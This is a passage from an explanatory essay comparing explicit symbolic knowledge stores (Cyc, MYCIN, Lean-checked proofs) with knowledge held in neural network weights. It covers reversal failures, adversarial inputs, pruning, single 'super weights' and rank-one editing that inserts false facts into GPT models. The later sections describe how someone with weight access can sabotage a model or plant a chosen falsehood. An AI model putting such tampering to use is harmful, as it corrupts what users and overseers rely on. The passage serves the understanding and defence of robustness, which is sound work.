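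A pause can work only if outsiders can find the machines running the AI. Hyperon is meant to run on scattered, ordinary computers, partly because it favours neural-network training methods that rely on local information. Goertzel argues that if such a system reached general intelligence, nobody could enforce a pause, and people could only choose between kinds of widely available AI. He prefers a kind whose reasoning outsiders can inspect, and he considers transformers close to black boxes.

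Anyone can also copy an open system and use it for harm. Goertzel responds that most of Hyperon's value would lie in a network of cooperating machines, with shared knowledge that keeps growing and records of which participants are trustworthy. A copy cut off from that network would soon fall behind. The remaining participants could watch for attacks and repair damage together, under rules that stop the richest from taking control.

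He acknowledges that a group with a lesser system might need only a brief lead in one field, such as engineered diseases, to cause a catastrophe, and that a state might rebuild enough of the network's advantages for itself. He also thinks no one has solved the problem of keeping powerful participants from capturing the network's governance.

Another problem with his point about pauses is that it assumes Hyperon or something like it will succeed. If general intelligence needs enormous data centres, governments may still be able to monitor them. Removing that need would then take away a safety measure that other people want to keep.

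The most important claim for storage is that people can inspect Hyperon's reasoning. This is true of conclusions that PLN derives from readable entries. But if a neural network reads a patient's notes and writes "allergic to penicillins" into the graph, the readable chain starts at that entry and doesn't show how the neural network arrived at it. Byrnes's objection to code with a million nonsense names also applies to a graph with billions of machine-written entries. Openness would provide tamper evidence through a public record of changes, but it would also let many participants write to the store, so edit resistance would depend on the network's rules.

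### A network proposes and a program checks

The combination with the strongest results so far comes from mathematics. It relies on Lean, a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs (Taylor, *Lean for the working mathematician*, 2026). Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes one company's system. Researchers enter a problem in ordinary language, a model translates it into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. If the checker rejects a proof, the model can revise it.

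Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, uses the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd as an example. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. To prove the theorem, a network has to supply a whole number m for which n² = 2m + 1.

Suppose the network first proposes m = 2k² + k. Then 2m + 1 is 4k² + 2k + 1, but n² is (2k + 1)², or 4k² + 4k + 1. These differ, so the checker rejects the proof. The network next proposes m = 2k² + 2k. Now 2m + 1 is 4k² + 4k + 1, which matches n², so the checker accepts the proof, whether the network found m by careful reasoning or by guessing.

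People therefore have to trust Lean's kernel, the small core that makes the final check on a proof, but they don't have to trust the network. They can also export a proof and check it with other programs. The kernel can have faults too. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026, and the developers produced a fix an hour after receiving the report.

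In September 2026 OpenAI used this method on one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. It proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, because a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time under a smooth force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group of about 10,000 AI agents working at once found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

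A month later OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Automatic checking matters more when papers arrive at that rate. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, reports that around 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. Three papers are too few to measure a difference in reliability, but a checker catches this kind of mistake.

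### What the checker cannot confirm

Lean guarantees that a proof fits the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. If someone mistakenly defined "odd" as n = 2k, Lean would still accept a proof that the square of an odd number is odd, because n² = 2(2k²). The theorem would actually be about even numbers. Lean's check uses "odd" only as a name, as in Wentworth's relabelling test.

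Xena gives a subtler example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. A natural-looking version in Lean is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. If the statement were instead true but weaker than intended, someone could prove it without noticing the mistake.

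Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper, for instance, presents an argument for a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result.

A statement can also be too long to check at a glance. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the building blocks of a large class of mathematical structures. The company Axiom's recent Lean version relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the writer of the Xena post had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Google DeepMind warns users of *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI translated into Lean, that people still need to check that the formal statements match the originals.

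A checked proof also does not show that the accompanying explanation is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument rewrote the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct form, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof even though the written argument was wrong.

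Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the written paper is stronger than the corresponding estimate in Lean, and another has a different proof. They argue that someone who reads the written proof to learn why the theorem holds may not be reading the argument that Lean checked, though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

Most knowledge has no such checker. A program can confirm that "azithromycin is safe for Ada" follows from her medical record and the hospital's rules, but it can't confirm that the record describes Ada correctly, which takes a doctor or a laboratory test. Software engineers can run a program on test cases, and scientists can compare a prediction with a measurement, but both methods cover only the cases that somebody tries. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proof to the physical world to guarantee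 safety, which would need a trustworthy model of that world.

### Who decides what the symbols mean

A sceptic could accept all these results and still object that the network makes the important decisions. In Drexler's store, training sets the vectors that determine which entries match. Engram's rows are fixed after training, but the network's activations control the gate. A retrieval system can fetch the right passage and the network can still misread it. In Hyperon, a neural network may supply the entries the logic starts from, and in mathematics a model often writes the formal statement as well as the proof. Someone who altered the network could therefore change a system's conclusions without changing any stored statement.

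How serious this is depends on whether the explicit part can overrule the network. Suppose a network reads medical notes and suggests prescriptions. If it only consults a list of drugs that are unsafe for each patient, it may still suggest one of them. If a separate program blocks every listed drug, as the hospital's rule did earlier, the network can't prescribe one, even after somebody has tampered with its weights.

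The network could still harm Ada by failing to record her allergy. The hospital can reduce that risk by having a pharmacist compare each patient's list with the original notes. This is practical because the entries are short sentences, whereas no pharmacist could check a billion weights. People would then have to trust the lists and the blocking program, but not the network, to keep listed drugs from patients. This works only for rules based on entries that people can confirm, such as "never prescribe a listed drug", and not for rules such as "do what is best for the patient".

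## Where each form breaks, and how each grows

The hospital's rule against listed drugs works because it covers a narrow question and people keep its lists complete. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s depended on similar conditions. In *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called such programs "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their intended scope and usually didn't detect their own limitations.

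### A prescription for cholera

McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial blood infections. It asked about symptoms and laboratory results, applied its rules and recommended antibiotics. In this field it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists.

If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before the two weeks were up. A doctor knows to treat the diarrhoea too. MYCIN's rules had terms for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics but not for death, so no rule could account for the patient dying before the treatment ended.

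MYCIN handled some other gaps more safely. It was finished before researchers understood the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease. When a user entered a bacterium missing from its list, it displayed "unrecognized response". The cholera answer was more dangerous because a rule matched and the result looked like any other recommendation.

*Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) gives two more examples. A loan program approves an 18-year-old who claims to have held the same job for 20 years. A skin disease program diagnoses measles when given answers about a rusty 1969 Chevrolet. The first program lacks the fact that people don't start work before they are born, and the second lacks the fact that cars don't catch diseases, because nobody had thought these facts worth writing down.

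### Writing down common sense

Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to supply such facts. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that brittleness and the labour of construction held back large programs, and hoped that one big store of general knowledge would ease both problems. When people's specialist knowledge runs out, they fall back on general knowledge or on an analogy with another field. A doctor with no suitable rule might think of an infection as an invasion and try to contain it. A big store would also make new entries easier to write, because staff could copy and edit similar ones.

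Cyc's staff mostly wanted to record what books leave out. Lenat (1995) gives the example that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Panton and colleagues explain why the staff didn't just have a program read text. In "The police arrested the protestors because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the protestors. A program that knows nothing about police or protests can't tell which group "they" refers to, so Lenat concluded that people had to enter common sense by hand before a machine could learn much from text.

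Lenat and Marcus describe how the staff found things to enter. The staff might take a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that the head belongs to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. Before entering this fact, the staff looked for the broadest version that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads".

Generalising saved a lot of work. Cyc would have needed about 50 million separate statements to know that nothing can be both a moose and a mouse, and the same for every other pair among 10,000 kinds of living thing. The staff instead gave Cyc the standard biological classification and a single rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

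### What Cyc achieved

In the 1995 article, also titled *CYC*, Lenat reported that a hundred person-years of work had produced about a million handwritten statements. Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), an obituary for the project and the best recent account of it, gives totals of 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about $7 per rule. *Linas Labor* (Knees, 2026) gives a count of 25 million rules by 2023.

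The early spending is less certain. Cycorp, which Lenat set up to continue the project, says on its website that $100 million went into Cyc in the decade or so before the company existed. But a figure from 2002 for the total up to then is only $60 million.

Lenat expected growth to speed up once Cyc had enough knowledge to learn by reading. In 2001 he hoped it would have 100 million statements by 2007, about as many as he thought a typical person knew. Liu estimates that the number of statements doubled roughly every six years, a rate that would bring it to 100 million around 2032. The cost of a statement fell from about $5 between 1990 and 2010 to $0.70 after 2015. Liu suspects this was partly because the later entries included many specialised business rules, which are easier to write. In 2023 Cyc's staff were still checking every new statement by hand.

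In 2016 Lenat declared Cyc more or less finished and ready for commercial use. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, published that year, mentions work with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Cyc had paying customers, but Liu finds no evidence that it was generally intelligent and adds that Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. Even Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who sympathise with the symbolic approach, observed in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc.

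In a 2002 public test of handwritten knowledge, Cycorp and two other teams each spent six months turning part of a chemistry syllabus, about 70 textbook pages, into explicit statements. Their programs then answered new questions in the style of an American exam that earns school pupils college credit, and got between 30% and 50% right. According to *Knowledge Representation in Practice*, a set of slides about the project, the best program earned roughly a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, a respectable grade, though on a very restricted syllabus. Cyc had trouble justifying its answers, which is supposed to be a strength of explicit storage.

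Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* puts the cost of encoding textbooks as symbolic knowledge at $10,000 per page. At that price, encoding a thousand 500-page textbooks would cost $5 billion.

### Why a bigger store is slower to search

The more rules a program has, the more it may have to search. If a question takes five steps of backward reasoning and ten rules could apply at each step, the program may have to consider 10⁵, or 100,000, chains of rules. If the program gains enough rules that twenty could apply at each step, the number rises to 20⁵, or 3.2 million, which is 32 times as many.

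Not every new rule has this effect, since a program can ignore rules about chemistry when it answers a question about rent. But common-sense rules, such as "physical objects have parts", apply almost everywhere, and Cyc was built to collect them. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from everything in Cyc could produce tens of billions of new conclusions.

A large store also contains contradictions. Panton and colleagues imagine a father who tells his child that Dracula is a vampire, and then that vampires don't exist. Cyc handles this by assigning each statement to a context, such as fiction or the real world, and requiring consistency only within a context. This also speeds up the search, because the program can skip irrelevant contexts. But somebody has to pick the right context for each new statement. Researchers who studied the academic version of Cyc in 2010 found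 that this could easily take a trained specialist several minutes.

Cyc's speed comes mainly from the specialised reasoning modules described earlier, and people have to write those too. When Cyc is too slow at a new task, the staff show its chain of reasoning to experts who do the task quickly and ask how they avoid so many steps. The staff often turn the answer into another module. Cycorp could not meet this need for labour simply by hiring more people. According to Lenat and Marcus, its experiments with larger teams generally reduced total output because the work became less coherent.

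### What Cyc's defenders say

Cyc's defenders can point to how much of its knowledge it reused. Lenat said in 2019 that the Cleveland Clinic project needed about 120,000 new statements, roughly 0.5% of the store, and that 95% of the statements Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries were already there. If so, the general store saved work on a new application, as promised in the 1985 plan. But these are the company's own figures, and they don't show whether a program built only for the clinic would have done as well.

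Marcus, in *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*, doesn't expect Cyc to replace language models, but argues that somebody still has to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it, as Lenat tried to do. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" that showed the need to go beyond logic alone.

Explicit storage doesn't require people to write the knowledge by hand. Sowa (2026), in *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc*, describes work since 2000 on deriving symbolic knowledge from existing sources, more recently with the help of language models. Cyc's record is therefore strong evidence against writing a general intelligence's knowledge by hand, but weaker evidence against storing it as statements. If a machine wrote the statements, people wouldn't have to, but the search problem would remain and people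 would have far more entries to check.

### How much a weight can hold

A neural network can learn facts without anyone entering them by hand, but it needs enough capacity to store them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much capacity is needed. They trained language models on biographies of invented people, filled with randomly chosen facts. Because the facts were random, a model could not guess them from general knowledge, and the researchers knew exactly how much information there was to learn.

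The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits.

| Fact about a person | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
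| **Total** | | **47.59** |

The biographies also give the city where each person works, but this follows from the employer and so adds nothing.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that well-trained models stored about 2 bits per parameter (in practice, per weight) across a wide range of sizes and designs. One biography, excluding the person's name, takes the equivalent of about 24 parameters. A model with a billion parameters can hold 2 billion bits, or about 42 million biographies. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

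For a rough comparison with Cyc, suppose that each of its 30 million rules carries 80 bits, about as much as a 100-character English sentence. The rules would total 2.4 billion bits and fit into 1.2 billion parameters, which is small for a current language model. But a network that stored all the rules might still fail to draw the right conclusions from them.

The 2-bit figure also assumes training on each fact about 1,000 times, whereas a knowledge base needs only one entry. With 100 repetitions, the capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When useless text outnumbered useful text by seven to one, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text. Marking the useful text with a special label reduced the loss to a factor of two, because the models learned which text was worth remembering.

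Later estimates are similar or somewhat higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate by John Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter, and gives an overall range of 2 to 4.

Li also tested real knowledge, with about 1,300 questions on facts from common to very obscure. Among 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of percentage points to the share of correct answers. Scores can grow this slowly while storage grows steadily because the extra storage goes to increasingly rare facts. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably identify the field and one piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

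Newer models were no better than older ones of the same size at recalling such facts, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Better training can fit a general method into fewer weights, but nobody can use general principles to work out the year a particular museum opened. Adding facts to distributed knowledge therefore requires more weights, and each fact must be repeated many more times than in a knowledge base.

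As a model grows to hold more knowledge, its answers don't have to slow down at the same rate. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models that divide their weights among 32 "experts" and use only 8.8% of the weights at a time, and found that capacity for knowledge fell by a factor of only 1.3. Li's tests also found that a model's total parameter count predicted its knowledge better than the number of parameters it used for each word.

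### Facts that run in one direction

A person who learns that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can also say who directed it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often could not. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that Berglund's team paired invented celebrities with invented descriptions, so that the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. The team then trained models further on sentences that always put the name first. When a prompt began with the description, the right name was no more likely to follow than random words.

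Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. When asked to name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, it was right 79% of the time. When given a parent it had named correctly and asked for the famous child, it was right only 33% of the time.

A knowledge base stores one statement linking the director to the film, and its program can search for either. The grid memory described earlier is closer to a language model. It returns a value when given the key, but recovering the key from the value requires running the grid in the opposite direction, which an ordinary pass through a network never does. Although the weights contain the link, the network doesn't retrieve it when a question starts from the value.

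How a model is trained makes a large difference. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which learned to predict the next word, with GLM, which learned to fill gaps using the text on both sides. On one of the reversal tasks, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that adding more text doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and a model may never see them in the other order. They trained models on every text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, which greatly improved recall in the reverse direction.

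These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how often the best models of late 2026 make this mistake. The failure also affects only facts that a model recalls from its weights. Even the older models could reverse a statement that appeared in the prompt, so a current model with a search tool can often avoid the problem by finding a page that contains the fact.

### Small changes, large errors

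Neural networks can also fail on inputs that look ordinary. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference. A network classified the original as a panda with 58% confidence and the altered version as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Researchers call such inputs adversarial because they are designed to cause errors.

A simple sum shows how this can happen. Suppose a program adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and answers "panda" if the total is positive. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.01. If every change instead pushes the total the same way, it moves by 1, a hundred times as far. Damage tolerance and edit resistance, discussed earlier, differ in the same way, but there the changes are to the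 weights instead of the input. Overlapping features inside the network may be another cause.

Scale has helped less with resistance to misleading inputs than with knowledge. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues studied networks that sort tiny pictures into ten classes. These networks are almost always right on ordinary pictures, but the best result on pictures altered to mislead them was about 74%, even after training designed to prevent such errors. The team calculated that larger networks and more data would raise this only slowly, to a ceiling of around 90%. People also scored about 90%, partly because some of the alterations changed what a picture seemed to show. These figures are for small image classifiers, so we can't infer from them how the leading language models of 2026 respond to inputs designed to mislead them.

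### Broader knowledge and gentler failure

By late 2026, neural networks can discuss almost any subject, write working software and settle famous open problems in mathematics, such as the Navier–Stokes problem described earlier. No handwritten system comes close. Neural networks have also learned much of the common sense that Lenat thought people would have to enter first, and they learned it from ordinary text. A current language model can correctly answer who feared violence in the sentence about the protestors, whether cars get measles, and whether a cholera patient urgently needs fluids.

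The evidence that distributed learning scales better is very strong. Companies have spent far more on language models than anyone spent on Cyc, so the comparison is uneven. But the spending gap partly reflects how well each approach scales, because training can turn more money and computing into more knowledge, while Cycorp got less done when it enlarged its teams.

It is much less clear whether neural networks also fail less sharply. They handle more unfamiliar questions than MYCIN did, but much of this comes from breadth. A system trained on text about cholera, cars and credit gets fewer questions outside its knowledge, but that doesn't show how it responds when it gets one. In May 2024 GPT-4o correctly identified Hackergame as an annual hacking contest held by a Chinese university, but when Li asked about it, the model made up the names of its challenges. By April 2026 several leading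 models could list real challenges from several years of the contest. They did better because they had more knowledge, which doesn't show whether they would make up details of a more obscure contest.

MYCIN's developers could at least give doctors a complete list of the bacteria it covered, but nobody can write such a list for a language model. We can use Li's questions to estimate how often a model will be right about facts of a given obscurity, but they don't show whether its answer about a particular patient is right, which is what a doctor needs to know.

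## Altering knowledge held in weights

A fact such as "Oslo is in Norway" may be easy to change in a neural network, even though the network has no line stating the fact that someone could find and rewrite. The memory described earlier, which holds three facts in four weights, illustrates this on a small scale. Its weights are w = (0.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0.5), and it outputs 1 for true and −1 for false.

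### Damaging and editing the three-fact memory

Losing a weight means setting it to zero. The table gives the memory's answers after several kinds of loss and after one deliberate change.

| Change to the weights | Paris is in France | Rome is in Spain | Oslo is in Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Lose weight 1 | 0.75 | −1.25 | 0.75 |
| Lose weight 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lose weight 3 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
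| Lose weight 4 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| Lose weights 1 and 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Add (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Every answer keeps the right sign if any single weight is lost, but the second weight, which is the largest, matters more than the others. Losing it shrinks all three answers to a quarter of their size. Losing it together with any other weight erases two of the three facts, while losing any two of the others erases none.

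Unlike the other rows, the last row reverses the Oslo fact completely and leaves the Paris and Rome facts unchanged. The added numbers are −2 times Oslo's key, which is ½(1, 1, −1, −1), and they don't affect the other two facts because the three keys are orthogonal. Someone who didn't know the key and added 1 or −1 to each weight at random would have a one in sixteen chance of making this change.

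Knowing the key is a much bigger advantage in a larger memory, just as a chosen change to many pixels did far more than a random one in the panda example. With 10,000 weights, the edit would still move its target answer by 2, but a random change of the same size would typically move any given answer by only about 0.02. Spreading a fact over many weights therefore protects it against random damage, but not against someone who knows its key. The 1,000 constraints discussed earlier gave more protection, because even an informed person had to reverse 201 of them.

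The edit also has a side effect on an unstored statement whose key, ½(1, 1, 1, −1), overlaps with Oslo's key. Its output changes from a weak "true" of ½ to a weak "false" of −½. Many keys overlap in a real network, so side effects are a much greater concern there.

### How much of a network can go

Engineers prune a network, or remove some of its weights, to make it smaller and cheaper to run. They often judge the result by perplexity, a measure of the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next word. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely words.

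In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) removed half the weights from the main layers of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. Its perplexity improved slightly, from 8.35 to 8.21, and its average accuracy on five tests stayed at about 70%. Smaller models were less resistant to this removal, and the perplexity of a version with 125 million weights rose from 27.7 to 36.9.

The pruning program chose weights that the model could do without and adjusted the remaining ones to compensate, which is less like accidental damage than deliberate editing. When Frantar and Alistarh instead removed the half of OPT-175B's weights closest to zero, without adjusting the rest, perplexity rose to about 43,000 and the model became useless. With this cruder method, accuracy held up only until about 10% of the weights were removed.

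Choosing well which weights to remove can make it unnecessary to adjust the ones that remain. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) ranked weights by their size multiplied by the strength of the activations they act on, since even a small weight matters if it multiplies a large number. They removed the lowest-ranked weights without changing the others and got results competitive with those of methods that adjust the remaining weights.

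A control experiment in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) comes closer to random damage. Removing a set of weights chosen for their influence on one kind of output changed that output sharply. The researchers then removed random sets with the same number of weights in each part of the network and a similar range of weight sizes. In all three draws, this changed neither that output nor the models' general abilities. The chosen and random sets differed only in whether the weights had been picked for their effect, so this is good evidence that damage tolerance and edit resistance are separate properties in real networks too.

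A model can lose only so much before it fails, even when engineers choose what to remove. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLaMA2-7B collapses when around 50% of it is removed as whole structures instead of scattered weights. Test scores can also miss some of the harm. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that pruned models tend to get stuck repeating the same words or phrases, even after further training has restored some of their knowledge.

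### Single weights that a model cannot lose

A single weight can matter even more in a language model than the second weight does in the three-fact memory. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting one particular weight in Llama-7B to zero made the model produce gibberish.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1% | 5.67 |
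| One "super weight" removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other very large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |

The super weight, though not the largest in the model, matters because it helps produce one enormous activation, which the later layers pass along at the same size whatever the input. Without the super weight, the model gives far too much probability to words such as "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81%, but the damaged one ranks "the" first, with a probability of only 9%. Restoring the activation by hand recovers only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways. Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three such weights, and none had more than six.

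Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect in five models. Removing one weight from Mistral-7B cut its accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions from 80% to 26%, about chance level. They found no effect in five other models, but they had picked the weights in those models by size alone, which is a poor guide, so the test may have missed super weights.

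Newer designs also have such weak points. In models that divide their weights among "experts", a very small number of experts are pivotal to the calculations, according to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*.

Random damage to a model's weights can occasionally be disastrous. Each weight is stored as a short string of bits, and cosmic rays or an unstable voltage can flip one. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) simulated this by flipping about 3 in every 10,000 bits in OPT-125M, a small language model. In most of 500 trials the model worked almost normally, but in 26 its perplexity rose above 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442. They traced some of these failures to a single flipped bit each. The affected weights all multiplied the same activation, which reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so an error in one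 of these weights had about 30 times the usual effect.

As a remedy, they distributed the information more evenly by rewriting each layer to mix its strongest activations with the others. The layer still performs the same calculation, apart from rounding. An activation of 6 spread evenly over 900 positions, for example, becomes 6/√900, or 0.2, in each. After this change, none of the models they tested collapsed in 1,000 trials of random flips. Reproducing one of the single-bit failures would also require changing thousands of bits.

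This supports the old connectionist claim that spreading information out makes a system more tolerant of damage. Spreading information out also makes one kind of sabotage harder, but it offers little protection against a person who can rewrite a whole layer. The rewritten layer performs the same calculation, so the same edit can still be made with different numbers.

A saboteur can break a model by changing one critical weight, but training such weights is a poor way to edit the model's knowledge. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the most critical weights of a model with about a billion parameters, keeping the rest fixed. Its accuracy on the science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers, accuracy rose to 64%, though they ran this comparison only once.

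### Keys and values inside a transformer

To reverse the Oslo fact, an editor needs its key. Trained networks have something similar in their feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that such a layer has almost the same formula as a key-value memory:

output = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the list of activations entering the layer, kᵢ is the key of memory i, and vᵢ is its value. The function f replaces negative numbers with zero. If x has a dot product of 2 with one key and −1 with another, the layer outputs twice the first value and none of the second.

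Geva and colleagues studied a language model with 16 layers and 4,096 of these memories in each. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television programmes.

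No single memory normally determines the model's answer. A typical input activated hundreds of memories in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top predicted word differed from that of every individual memory. An editor who changed one memory's value therefore could not count on changing the model's answer.

### Rank-one model editing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) instead used a whole pattern of activations as the key, as in the three-fact example. They treated part of a feed-forward layer as one of Kohonen's grid memories.

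In "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", Kevin Meng and colleagues first looked for the layers that matter when a model recalls a fact. They gave a model phrases such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and recorded its activations. They scrambled the name "Space Needle" so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones made it answer "Seattle" again. Across 1,000 statements, feed-forward layers in the middle of the network had the largest effect, at the point where the model processes the end of the subject's name.

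Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), changes the grid of weights W in one of these layers:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The key k is the pattern of activations that stands for the subject, and v is the value that makes the model give the new answer. The difference v − Wk is the gap between the output the editor wants and the layer's current output. C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually overlap.

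In the three-fact memory, the keys are orthogonal and we can take C to be the identity, so C⁻¹k is k. The new value is −1 and the current answer is 1, so the gap is −2. The formula adds −2 × ½(1, 1, −1, −1), which is (−1, −1, 1, 1), the same change as before.

C matters when keys overlap. Suppose an editor wants to lower the answer for the key (1, 0) by 2, and the key (0.6, 0.8) is very common. Adding (−2, 0) would do this, but it would also lower the common key's answer by 1.2. The factor C⁻¹ changes the addition to roughly (−2, 1.5), which still lowers the first answer by 2 but leaves the common key's answer almost unchanged, since −2 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.

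In a rank-one edit, two lists of numbers determine the whole change. For a grid of weights with 1,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the edit can alter all 4 million weights, but 5,000 numbers are enough to describe it. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), this regularity can help identify the edited layer.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and 2,000 to GPT-J (6 billion).

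| How often | GPT-2 XL before | GPT-2 XL after | GPT-J before | GPT-J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false answer is more likely than the true one | 22.2% | 100.0% | 16.3% | 99.9% |
| The same, when the question has different wording | 24.7% | 96.4% | 18.6% | 99.1% |
| The true answer is still more likely for similar subjects | 78.1% | 75.4% | 83.0% | 78.9% |

The last row measures leakage, where an edit also changes facts about similar subjects, for instance by making another physicist a doctor too. ROME caused a little leakage. Ordinary further training on the false statement inserted it into GPT-J just as well, but afterwards the model favoured the true answer for similar subjects only 10% of the time.

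These results are strong evidence that distributed storage doesn't resist targeted edits. Someone with write access to the weights can replace one fact among a huge number and leave similar facts mostly intact. But each edit works in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, as we would expect from the reversal curse.

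### Editing a fact somewhere other than where it is stored

ROME's success seemed to show where a model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. They located each fact with Meng and colleagues' restoration method and edited it at nine layers. If the edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best at the layers where that fact appears to be stored.

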